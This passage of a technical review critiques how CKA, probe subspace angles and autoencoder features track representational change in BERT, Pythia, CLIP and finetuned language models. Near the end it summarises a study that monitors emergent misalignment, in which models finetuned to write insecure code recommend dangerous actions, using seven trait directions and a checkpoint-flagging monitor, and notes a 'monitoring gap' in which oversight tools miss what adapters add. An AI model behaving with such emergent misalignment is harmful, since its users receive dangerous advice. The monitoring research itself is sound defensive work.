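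Layers can also become less similar to one another during training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between the layers of a language model at successive checkpoints. Many pairs of layers were very similar early in training, but their similarity later fell and the heatmap of CKA values separated into clearer blocks. Such heatmaps show when layers take on distinct roles, but they can stay the same while every layer's representation changes, as Nguyen and colleagues found in image networks.

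### Angles between successive probes

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues asked when BERT acquires different kinds of linguistic information and whether the directions that carry it stay the same afterwards. They used five training runs with different random seeds. Each run had 29 published checkpoints covering 2 million steps, but the first after initialisation was at step 20,000, when performance on many tasks had already stabilised. They therefore retrained the early part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints per run, bringing the total to 290.

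For each checkpoint, they trained a probe on each of nine tasks:

1. The probe takes a weighted average of a token's vectors across all layers, learning how much weight to give each layer.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix θ with one column of weights per class, such as noun or verb, to predict the token's label.
3. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises complicated probes, so the probe should use only what it needs.
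4. The columns of θ span the task's subspace. The principal angles between the subspaces from successive checkpoints measure how far it moved.

The tasks ranged from parts of speech and named entities to sentiment and question answering. Performance rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5% of training, while the subspaces moved by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, this angle had fallen to between 5° and 20°. Part-of-speech performance had levelled off by about step 10,000, so the paper concludes that subspaces keep shifting after performance levels off.

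Performance on named entities kept improving after 100,000 steps, especially for people and organisations, and performance on sentiment also improved late in training. Continued movement is therefore less surprising for those tasks.

The team also compared the subspaces of different tasks and found that those for parts of speech and grammatical dependencies overlapped heavily. The subspaces of related tasks overlapped most between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and later separated.

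### What the angles can and can't establish

The checkpoints were 100 steps apart up to step 1,000 and then 1,000 steps apart up to step 20,000. The published checkpoints after that are about 70,000 steps apart on average. A longer gap gives a subspace more time to move, so the fall from 45° to 20° or less understates how much the movement slowed.

The size of the slowdown depends on how the subspace moved. If it turned steadily in one direction, 20° over 70,000 steps would be about 160 times slower than 45° over 1,000 steps. If it moved at random, the angle would grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and the slowdown would be only about 19-fold. Angles before and after step 1,000 are also hard to compare because the gap between checkpoints grows tenfold there.

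Retraining the probes is a more serious problem for the claim about late movement. Two probes trained on the same checkpoint will usually differ a little if their starting weights or data order differ. An angle between probes from different checkpoints is evidence that the network changed only if it is larger than the angle retraining produces on a single checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did not report that second angle. They used probes on the untrained network as a control for how much information the representations contain, but this doesn't measure the effect of retraining.

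The probe's design could make the floor substantial. Adding the same vector to every column of θ doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the differences between classes. For a two-class task such as sentiment, the labels therefore determine only one of the two directions in the subspace. The penalty shrinks the other, but the angle calculation rescales every direction to length 1, so even a tiny leftover component can affect the result. Starting every probe from the same random weights might hide this error without removing it.

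Research on gradients shows how large such a floor can be. Some training methods save memory by restricting each update to a small subspace, which they periodically re-estimate from new gradients. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) re-estimated this subspace on one pretrained language model with 160 million parameters and found a mean angle of about 63° between estimates. This number doesn't apply to BERT, because gradients from small batches are much noisier than a probe fitted to a full dataset.

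The angles between successive probes late in training give a rough upper bound on how far retraining alone rotates a probe. If it typically rotated a probe by 40°, these angles would be unlikely to be as small as 5–20°. Most of the 45° movement in early training is therefore probably real, unless probes are much less stable when the features are still weak. The final 5–20° could be entirely retraining error.

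Evidence that doesn't rely on the angles suggests that BERT kept changing. The study also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe together with the labels it fails to predict. A shorter codelength means that the information is easier to extract. For parts of speech, codelength kept shrinking after performance had levelled off, though this doesn't show that the subspace turned. The layer weights also changed between steps 10,000 and 500,000, as the tasks came to rely on different depths of the network, so a probe's directions could turn partly because it was reading from different layers.

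The angles of more than 80° between subspaces from different seeds may arise only because the networks' neuron coordinates are unrelated, since two random two-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768-neuron space are typically about 87° apart.

### Ten seeds for each Pythia model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the probe analysis on language models that predict the next token. They trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. They used seven of the nine tasks. The angle between successive probes rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20°. These trajectories were very similar across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94.

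The initial rise in the angle may partly reflect checkpoint spacing, because the gap between the earliest Pythia checkpoints doubles each time. The learning rate might explain the later fall, which spacing can't because the checkpoints are evenly spaced for most of the run. The angle peaked around step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its maximum, and then roughly followed it down. A falling angle is therefore weak evidence that a model has finished reorganising its representations, as its weights may only be changing by smaller amounts. In BERT the angle followed the learning rate less closely, staying near 45° until step 10,000 even though the learning rate was still rising.

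van der Wal and colleagues did not report an angle for retraining a probe on one checkpoint either, but they did compare the models' answers over time. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between a checkpoint and the final model was moderate at step 1,000, changed little until step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training. The models were still revising their answers while the angles were falling. The study doesn't test whether the two are connected, and movement wasn't always an improvement. In the smallest model, some of the late changes came with worse probe performance.

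### Following individual features

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* compares CKA with a method that tracks individual features through training. The researchers trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At selected epochs, they fitted a sparse autoencoder with 960 features to each of the 12 layers, using only the token that summarises the whole image. To track a feature, they recorded its activations on 50,000 images and looked for a similar pattern at other epochs and layers. They applied the original autoencoder to the new activations, also searched a newly trained autoencoder for the closest match, and kept the higher of the two similarity scores.

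The comparison with CKA used layer 8 after the first epoch as the reference and scored it against all 12 layers over 120 epochs. CKA showed one general trend, but individual features from the same starting point followed different paths. Some stayed in one layer, some spread across several, and others moved to earlier layers.

CKA would miss this because each cell of its heatmap combines all the features into one number, weighted by variance. If one feature disappears from a layer while another becomes stronger, the cell may hardly change.

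The comparison illustrates this limitation but doesn't measure it. It uses one reference point and a handful of chosen features, and it doesn't test whether the feature paths predict anything that CKA misses. The matching criterion can also be weak, because a feature counts as present wherever its similarity exceeds half of its best score away from the reference point. If that best score is only 0.2, a score of 0.11 is enough. Autoencoders can also divide the same activations into different features when retrained, so the method can show differences even when the activations haven't changed. The researchers trained only one model size and left repetition with several seeds to future work.

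Overall, features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mainly early in training. The average shift was about 2.5 layers in the most affected parts of the network. Features in deeper layers settled near one layer sooner than those in early layers did. This does not necessarily contradict the CKA results for Pythia, because the relative strengths of a layer's features can change, which would lower CKA, even if none of them move to another layer.

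### Why this is not a head-to-head test

Most of these studies found that change slowed as training went on, and several found that it continued after some measure of performance had levelled off. They don't show whether CKA or a subspace measure tracks training better, because they also differ in almost everything else.

| Study | What it compares | Reference | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon and Dar | All of a layer's activations | Every other checkpoint | Test images |
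| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | What each step adds to the residual stream | Final checkpoint | Last batch of training text |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | A probe's directions, drawn from all layers | Previous checkpoint | Labelled text for nine tasks |
| van der Wal and colleagues | A probe's directions, drawn from all layers | Previous checkpoint | Labelled text for seven tasks |
| *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* | Individual features | Chosen epochs and layers | ImageNet images |

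The two Pythia studies allow the closest comparison, since both include models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In the CKA study, larger models settled earlier, whereas the probe angles followed nearly the same path at every size. These results may be compatible, because the CKA study's clearest contrast involves a model with 2.8 billion parameters, well beyond the range of the probe study. Distance from the final model and movement since the previous checkpoint are also different quantities. Two models could slow down at the same time even if one was still much further from its final state.

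Running both kinds of measure on one set of activations would not be difficult. *Pico* (Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolkit that saves activations during language model training and can compute both CKA and PWCCA from them, though its own case studies use neither. The comparison would require turning on the toolkit's option to save activations from a fixed evaluation batch. By default it uses the current training batch, which changes between checkpoints, so the rows of the activation matrices wouldn't match. A fair test would also need an independent standard for judging the measures, such as how many of a model's answers change between the same two checkpoints.

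## Centered kernel alignment during finetuning

The complaint that CKA is too noisy to follow fine-grained changes during finetuning has no clear published source, so there is no original experiment to check. The nearest published remarks concern other problems. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, describes CKA as picking up only noise when applied to matrices of gradients rather than activations. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* criticizes CKA's resolution, but in a network trained from scratch. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* studies noise in the training data and uses CKA to compare models finetuned on clean and noisy examples.

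One can still test the complaint that CKA is "noisy", which could mean any of four problems. Scatter would make scores overlap for finetuning methods that really differ, or make the curve jump between checkpoints for no reason. Insensitivity would leave the curve smooth but nearly flat. Most published results compare only the endpoints of a run, so they mainly test whether CKA can distinguish finetuning methods.

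### Forgetting in an image model

The best error bars come from *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026). CLIP matches images with text, so it can sort images into categories it has only seen described in words. Finetuning it on one task usually damages this ability. Xia finetuned CLIP on satellite or pet photographs, either updating the whole image encoder or using LoRA, with four learning rates and three seeds. After each of six epochs, Xia computed CKA between the finetuned and original models on about 200 images from the new task, averaging over the encoder's 12 blocks.

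For each method, the table shows the learning rate that did best on validation images. The last two columns give the share of CLIP's original accuracy that remained on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories. Xia added the textures and traffic signs later to check the conclusions.

| New task | CKA, full finetuning | CKA, LoRA | Accuracy kept, full finetuning | Accuracy kept, LoRA |
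|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 0.802 ± 0.015 | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 41% | 86% |
| Pets | 0.676 ± 0.024 | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 22% | 98% |
| Textures | 0.743 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.004 | 21% | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 0.711 ± 0.007 | 0.876 ± 0.002 | 7% | 67% |

In every row, the gap in CKA between the two methods is more than six times the larger standard deviation. All eight standard deviations are between 2% and 8% of the drop from 1, and this percentage doesn't grow as the drop gets smaller, which fits the rough rule that the error in 1 − CKA shrinks along with 1 − CKA. Three seeds give only a crude estimate of the spread, which reflects randomness in training but not in the choice of images, because the images were fixed.

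Ranking the 48 runs on satellite and pet photographs by CKA gave nearly the same order after the first epoch as after the sixth, with a rank correlation of 0.998. CKA's rank correlation with the accuracy a run finally kept was 0.959 after one epoch and 0.960 at the end. Scores that were mostly noise couldn't produce correlations this high. But the learning rates covered a 33-fold range, which made many of the comparisons between runs easy, and a typical run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. Among runs that shared a dataset and method, CKA's average correlation with the accuracy kept was lower, at 0.79.

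CKA wasn't clearly better than simpler measures either. The distance the model's output vectors moved gave a rank correlation of −0.92, and the relative change in the weights gave −0.84. Based on Xia's confidence intervals, neither correlation was clearly different from CKA's. Xia also used each measure to choose among the satellite runs whose accuracy was within two points of the best. Choosing by CKA gave a run that kept 50% of the original accuracy, and choosing by output distance gave one that kept 57%, compared with 41% for a random choice.

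The CKA values are probably too high. Xia used the ordinary formula with about 200 images, and each block of this encoder has 768 neurons, so the upward bias could be large. The bias matters less for ranking runs than for judging how far a single run drifted.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a larger contrast in *RL's Razor*, where they finetuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. They compared supervised finetuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for writing correct answers of its own. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised finetuning reduced the model's performance on unrelated benchmarks much more.

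To see whether the representations had changed too, they ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the original model and through finetuned models with similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning.

These scores are CKNNA, although the figure's caption calls them CKA. CKNNA uses the CKA formula but counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models. Ordinary CKA on the same activations could be much higher, for instance if supervised finetuning rearranged paragraphs on similar subjects but kept different subjects apart. In the appendix's formula, pairs that stop being neighbours drop out of the numerator and the denominator. If the score was computed this way, the 0.56 describes only the pairs that remained neighbours, and the true disruption could be greater.

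The appendix gives neither error bars nor the number of paragraphs. The gap of 0.38 is about 16 times the largest standard deviation in Xia's table, so random variation is unlikely to explain it, though a score based on a few neighbours usually varies more than CKA. *PRISM*'s CKA of about 1.0 across a stage of reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion.

It is less clear that the change in representations explains the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The size of the change in its activations explained 52–55% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the finetuned model's output probabilities had moved from the original's, explained 96% when measured on the new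 task. In the language models, it explained 71%.

This seems to conflict with the CLIP results, in which ranking runs by CKA almost perfectly matched ranking them by forgetting. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured activation change as a plain distance, which is affected by rotations and rescaling that CKA ignores. They also found that the same amount of activation change went with different amounts of forgetting depending on the training method. All of the CLIP runs learned from labelled examples, so CKA might rank supervised runs well but fail to rank them against reinforcement learning runs.

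### Why later layers usually change more

Studies that compute CKA layer by layer usually find that finetuning changes the later layers most. When Griffiths and Musolesi finetuned four language models of two to eight layers on questions about who did what to whom, CKA with the pretrained model fell to 0.25–0.49 in the deeper layers, equivalent to an angle of 61–76°. They report error bars over five seeds for the task scores but none for the CKA values, though scatter could hardly explain a drop that large.

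The paper's other results suggest that pretraining was still useful despite a CKA of 0.25. In the largest model, full finetuning reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap between predicted and correct answers) of 65.8. The score was 44.7 with the pretrained layers frozen and 26.1 with frozen random layers. Nearly half of full finetuning's improvement over random layers was available without changing the pretrained layers, although the model could still adjust its input embeddings.

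Billa measured how change varied with depth in 240 finetuning runs on 15 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa computed 1 − CKA and Procrustes distance between the model before and after finetuning, using the same 290 texts at seven depths, and fitted a straight line to each measure's seven values. The two measures agreed on the sign of the slope in all 190 runs without the control described below, and in 189 of them the slope was positive, meaning that later layers had changed more. Neither replacing the texts with random Wikipedia sentences nor changing the seed in the two models that Billa retrained altered the ranking of the training objectives. A few hundred inputs therefore seem to be enough for this coarse comparison.

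Some training conditions favour the pattern by design. One used smaller learning rates for earlier layers, and another froze the bottom half of the network. Later layers also tend to receive larger gradients. To remove that difference, Billa ran a control that rescaled each layer's update after every step to one thousandth of the size of that layer's weights.

The table gives the slope of Procrustes distance with depth for two objectives. The first is the model's pretraining objective, predicting missing or next words. The second, SimCSE, trains the model to produce similar vectors from two slightly different passes over the same text, and dissimilar vectors for different texts.

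| Model | Pretraining objective, standard | Pretraining objective, equal steps | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

When the optimiser's steps were equal, the slope remained under the pretraining objective in every model except Pythia, but under SimCSE it disappeared or reversed in every model except BERT. A low CKA in the last layers may therefore reflect how large the optimiser's steps were there rather than anything particular about what those layers do. The results also depended on whether a model runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel, as Pythia and CodeGen do, or in sequence, as the other three do. The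 gap between the two designs' results narrowed in models with more than a billion parameters, where both kept a positive slope for next-word prediction.

These results support the argument in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations* against judging which layers are important by how similar each one remains to its starting state. Researchers have cited the smaller change in early layers as a reason to freeze them during finetuning.

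CKA also depends on how many weights finetuning can change. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) train only a few adjacent rows or columns of a weight matrix at a time. The slice rank is the number of rows or columns. They computed CKA between representations from before and after finetuning on six tasks, at slice ranks of 1, 3, 5 and 7. CKA stayed high at every rank on two tasks about whether a pair of texts means the same thing, but it fell in the upper layers as the rank increased on the sentiment and grammar tasks.

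The direction is unsurprising, since a wider slice has more weights to change. Telling rank 5 from rank 7 would require the spread between seeds at each rank. The high scores on the first two tasks fit the argument in *SliceFine* that pretrained features already contain most of what a new task needs. But CKA would also stay high if finetuning had changed only low-variance directions, so it can't confirm the argument alone.

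### Changed layers and causally important layers

If CKA located the parts of a network responsible for a new skill, the layers with the lowest scores should matter most to the task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that they mostly don't. The researchers finetuned four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then looked for the connections between components that each finetuned model relied on:

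1. They made a corrupted copy of each input by masking the important words, such as "tedious" in a film review.
2. For every connection in the network, they used gradients to estimate how much replacing its normal signal with the one from the corrupted input would change the model's preference for the right answer.
3. They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects and added up the scores in each layer.

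Keeping only these connections preserved at least 90% of performance. Replacing their signals with the corrupted ones reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore found important parts of the network, though the random connections were also quite important.

CKA between the original and finetuned models was lowest in about the last tenth of the layers, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones that had changed most. The evidence for this is less direct for CKA than for attention, because the paper plots importance next to the change in attention patterns for each layer but puts CKA in an appendix. It also compares the models only before and after finetuning, so it can't show whether the important layers changed early and then settled.

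The two methods measure different things, so the mismatch isn't a fault in CKA. A component that already performed its function before finetuning can be essential without changing at all. The last layers may change a great deal because the model has to produce its answers in a new form. One could test whether a layer's change matters by restoring that layer's original weights in the finetuned model and measuring how much performance drops.

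The researchers ran a similar experiment to study forgetting. When finetuning on one task hurt performance on another, they froze the components that both tasks relied on and repeated the finetuning. This improved performance on the second task in all nine cases, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary finetuning. CKA scores for whole layers couldn't have identified those components.

### Small changes within a run

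These studies all compare finetuned models with their starting point. None of them tests CKA between neighbouring checkpoints, where the complaint about noise would matter most. In the closest evidence, scores change smoothly but very little.

*AttnDiff* (2026) gives an example of CKA staying high after an entire finetuning run. The paper uses attention patterns as fingerprints to identify which model another was derived from, and compares the fingerprints with CKA. Between Llama-2-7B and Llemma-7B, a mathematics model derived from it, the centered Gram matrix changed by 17.7% of its size, but CKA was 0.986. The formula given earlier for a change at right angles to the original matrix predicts nearly the same value, 0.985.

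The paper also proves a limit that applies whatever the direction of the change. Let ε be the size of the change relative to the original centered Gram matrix. After scaling both matrices to length 1, the distance between them is at most 2ε. Since 1 − CKA is half the square of that distance,

1 − CKA ≤ 2ε²

At 17.7%, CKA therefore can't fall below 0.937. This insensitivity is useful for a fingerprint, which should survive finetuning, but not for tracking small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which studies how sensitive training is to its starting conditions, reports the arccosine of debiased CKA instead. For Llemma, the equivalent angle is 9.7°.

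Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured a language model at shorter intervals. Chopra finetuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and, for three of them, compared its activations with the original model's every 400 training examples. The comparison used the cosine between each token's vector before and after finetuning, averaged over up to 100 held-out texts, rather than CKA. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a fixed sparse autoencoder, trained on the original model, and compared the resulting features in the same way. The table shows the results for layer 22 during finetuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, with each cosine also converted to an angle.

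| Training examples | Raw activations | Angle | Autoencoder features | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 13.8° | 0.740 | 42.3° |
| 800 | 0.966 | 15.0° | 0.678 | 47.3° |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 15.6° | 0.637 | 50.4° |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 15.8° | 0.602 | 53.0° |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 16.3° | 0.557 | 56.2° |

The cosine scale exaggerates the difference between the raw activations, which look almost unchanged, and the features, which seem to drift steeply. Between 400 and 2,000 examples, the angle for the raw activations grew by 18% and the angle for the features by 33%. Most of the change in both happened before the first measurement.

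Neither score was noisy. Across the three tasks with repeated measurements and the three layers that Chopra tracked, there were 36 steps from one measurement to the next. The raw cosine rose in only one of them, by 0.001, and the feature cosine rose in only one, by 0.004. In many steps, the raw cosine in the earlier layers didn't change to three decimal places, which reflects low resolution rather than noise.

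The raw cosine could still lead to a different conclusion than CKA, because it responds to rotation and isn't centered. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports both CKA and a centered version of the cosine. It describes a low CKA as "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the inputs relate to one another. This overstates the case, because Davari and colleagues showed experimentally that moving one extreme input alone can lower CKA.

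Some of the features' steeper drift may come from the autoencoder itself. Each feature outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so it may describe the finetuned model's activations less accurately. One control would be to add random changes to the original activations, matched in size to the changes from finetuning, and pass the altered activations through the autoencoder. If the features' similarity then fell just as far, the drift in the table would be weak evidence that finetuning had rewritten particular features.

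## Subspace measures during finetuning

CKA studies of finetuning compare activations, while subspace studies often compare weight matrices. Two such weight comparisons gave nearly opposite results. One found principal angles of up to 90° between the weights before and after finetuning, and the other found that the main subspaces overlapped by more than 99.5%.

### Angles of up to 90° in a card game

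Jin and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game, as did a later paper with the same first author, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. The model receives four cards and must write an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but the researchers also tested the models with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in supervised finetuning and then fell, while accuracy under the original rules kept rising. LLaMA's accuracy under the changed rules fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and a later stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%.

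Both papers measured how far each training method rotated the singular vectors of weight matrices in the first layer. These angles, mentioned earlier, rise from 25–30° to 90°, and the curves for the two methods overlap. The papers conclude that both methods work mainly by rotating singular vectors, but do not explain the shared pattern.

Two unrelated matrices would produce much the same curve. LLaMA's key matrix, part of the attention step, is 1,024 × 4,096, so its input directions fill a quarter of the available dimensions. For two random subspaces that each fill a share α of a large space, up to one half, the smallest principal angle is given approximately by

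cos²θ = 4α(1 − α)

At α = 1/4 the smallest angle is 30°, and the rest spread fairly evenly up to 90°. The feed-forward matrix that Jin and colleagues plotted is 14,336 × 4,096 in LLaMA, which gives a smallest angle of 25°. Chance would also explain why the two curves overlap, because every pair of unrelated matrices of a given size has nearly the same angles.

The finetuned weights can't really have been unrelated to the original ones, because the models still worked and their singular values had moved by no more than 0.005. An error such as comparing mismatched matrices could explain the curves. The later paper's appendix also has a table of much smaller angles, measured from the original model at different values of k. Its last column is for a protected version of supervised finetuning, which removes the part of each update involving the leading singular vectors.

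| Leading directions compared, k | Supervised finetuning | Protected finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.00° | 0.00° |
| 16 | 0.09° | 0.00° |
| 64 | 0.71° | 0.00° |
| 256 | 0.84° | 0.00° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 0.70° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 11.79° |

The same update could count as no rotation, a rotation of less than 1° or one of 14°, depending on k. The paper doesn't state whether these are mean or largest angles. If they are the largest, a single weak direction could explain the jump at k = 512, since directions with small, closely spaced singular values rotate easily.

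Protection seemed to improve accuracy under the changed rules slightly. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary finetuning at nine of 12 checkpoints, and the average gain over all 12 was 1.6 percentage points, or about four of the 234 test problems. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this comparison. If the gain is real, rotations of less than 1° can affect accuracy.

The later paper also tested rotation by putting earlier singular values or singular vectors back into the finetuned models. Restoring the values made almost no difference, while restoring the vectors often changed accuracy considerably. Jin and colleagues had run a similar test, putting the singular vectors from supervised finetuning into the models trained with reinforcement learning. LLaMA's accuracy under the changed rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

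These tests are weaker evidence for rotation as a special mechanism than they appear. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, so almost any small update changes the singular vectors far more than the values. Because the values had barely changed, restoring all the vectors practically restores the whole matrix, so the tests only confirm that the weight changes affected accuracy, as expected.

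### An overlap above 99.5% in an image model

Ge and colleagues finetuned all the weights of a large vision transformer on each of eight image datasets and compared its attention query, key and value matrices with the originals. They kept enough singular vectors to account for 95% of the sum of squared singular values and computed the normalised overlap between the original and finetuned subspaces. The overlap was between 99.55% and 99.96% for every dataset and type of matrix.

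An overlap this high can't be due to chance. Even if the retained subspaces filled half of the 1,024 dimensions, two random ones would overlap by only about 50%. But the overlap is an average of squared cosines, so 99.55% could mean that every direction turned by 3.8°. An overlap of 99.5% could also mean that two of 400 directions turned by 90° and the other 398 didn't move.

The overlap also doesn't measure changes inside the subspace. If the columns of U and V are the retained left and right singular vectors, the finetuned weights could be USVᵀ for any invertible k × k matrix S, and the overlap would still be 100%. CERSA, the finetuning method that Ge and colleagues propose, discards the weakest directions, freezes U and V, and trains only S. Across the eight datasets, it averaged 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for full finetuning. This is better evidence than the overlap that the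 image model could learn these tasks within its main weight directions.

A model can forget a good deal during finetuning even when its main weight subspaces still overlap closely with the original ones. Ge and colleagues also finetuned on four of the datasets, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on the other three. Full finetuning reduced accuracy on those three by an average of 17.8% relative to the original model. LoRA reduced it by 2.3%, and CERSA raised it by 1.5%.

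### Why weight angles don't describe activations

How much a weight change affects the activations depends on the layer's inputs. Suppose a weight matrix amplifies one direction tenfold and leaves a second unchanged, but the inputs' standard deviation is 100 times as large along the second. The first is the leading direction of the weights, but the second accounts for 99% of the output variance. A large rotation of the first could therefore have little effect on the activations.

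In a small example from the card-game study, weights, activations and behaviour give different impressions of how the model changed. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* plotted the activations for 600 prompts along their first two principal components. Reinforcement learning moved accuracy under the changed rules back towards its early peak, but moved the activations slightly further from those of the peak checkpoint. Two components leave out most of a layer's directions, so the activations may have moved closer in others. Still, the plot shows no sign that the model recovered its accuracy by returning to its earlier representation.

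### Angles and CKA for the same LoRA adapters

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* reports both principal angles and CKA for the same finetuned models, so it is the closest available study to a direct comparison. The researcher finetuned Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples, using LoRA adapters with ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32.

The angles compare the two autoencoder dictionaries described earlier, a published one for the original model and a new one for the differences between the finetuned and original activations. CKA instead works directly on the activations. One score compares the original activations with the finetuned ones, and the other compares the original activations with the differences. The table shows the results for the rank-4 adapter.

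| Layer (of 42) | Mean principal angle | CKA, original and finetuned | CKA, original and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.3° | 0.999 | 0.353 |
| 18 | 72.9° | 0.987 | 0.080 |
| 22 | 72.4° | 0.983 | 0.194 |
| 32 | 74.4° | 0.971 | 0.547 |
| 38 | 74.6° | 0.938 | 0.670 |

The paper treats both the angles and the CKA scores for the differences as evidence that adapters add something unlike the original representation. Both measures support this in the middle layers, but they respond differently to depth and rank. Between layers 18 and 38, CKA with the difference rises from 0.08 to 0.67, while the mean angle changes by less than 2°. At layer 22, raising the rank from 4 to 32 lowers CKA from 0.19 to 0.09 but increases the angle only from 72.4° to 73.0°.

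The angles probably provide little information about the adapters, because they are close to the angles between random subspaces. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-neuron layer have a mean angle of about 77°, and the average across the study's 24 combinations of rank and layer is 73.7°. The smallest angle between random subspaces of this size would be about 59°, so the paper's emphasized finding of no angles below 20° would also be expected by chance.

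The comparison of individual directions has the same problem. The researcher matched each new direction to the most similar one in the published dictionary and found a mean cosine of about 0.071. The best match among 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.066, almost exactly the median in the study. The paper gives the random baseline as about zero, which is correct for a single random pair but not for a best match. The matches may be this close to chance because many of the new autoencoder's directions never moved far from their random starting values. The researcher acknowledges that the study lacks a baseline comparing two autoencoders trained on the original model.

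The top 64 directions appear to overlap more than chance predicts. The mean angle stayed within 2° of the reported values for every k from 64 to 512, whereas for random subspaces it would fall from about 84° to 71° as k increased.

Even with a well-trained autoencoder, a CKA of 0.67 and an angle of 74° wouldn't contradict each other. The adapter's changes could arrange the inputs much as the original activations do while using different directions in neuron space. Even a rarely active dictionary direction can also affect the angles.

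The paper also warns of a "monitoring gap", in which tools trained on the original model miss what an adapter adds. When the researcher passed the activation differences through the published autoencoder, the reconstruction error was larger than if the output had been all zeros. But that autoencoder was trained to reconstruct complete activations rather than differences. A fairer test would pass the finetuned activations through it and check whether the error was larger than for the original activations.

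The models' behaviour doesn't show which measure is more useful here, because the adapters produced the same outputs as the original model on the test prompts. The researcher also trained each adapter with only one random seed. A stronger comparison would use adapters that clearly changed the model's answers and compute both CKA and the angles between leading principal components from the same two activation matrices.

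### Seven directions chosen before finetuning

Researchers can fix a few meaningful directions in advance and measure how far the activations move along them, instead of estimating a new subspace at each checkpoint. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to detect emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model finetuned to write insecure code may start recommending dangerous actions in response to unrelated questions.

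The method has two phases. The first defines the directions, using only the model as it was before finetuning:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
2. For each trait, write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with the same 30 questions.
3. Record one layer's activations at the last token of each input. Subtract the average for the contradicting prompts from the average for the expressing prompts, and scale the result to length 1.

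The second phase measures each checkpoint:

1. Run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the same layer.
2. Take the dot product of this average with each trait direction and subtract the starting model's value. This gives seven numbers, which the researchers divide by the length of the starting model's average activation.
3. Use these numbers to predict how often the model gives misaligned answers, and flag the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

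The prediction comes from a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 48 LoRA finetuning runs on insecure code, harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary maths problems. To find the true rate, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

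The monitor was then tested on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three other datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the 6% standard. The table compares the trait directions with some of the alternatives. Ridge regression is a linear method that penalises large coefficients.

| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
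| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
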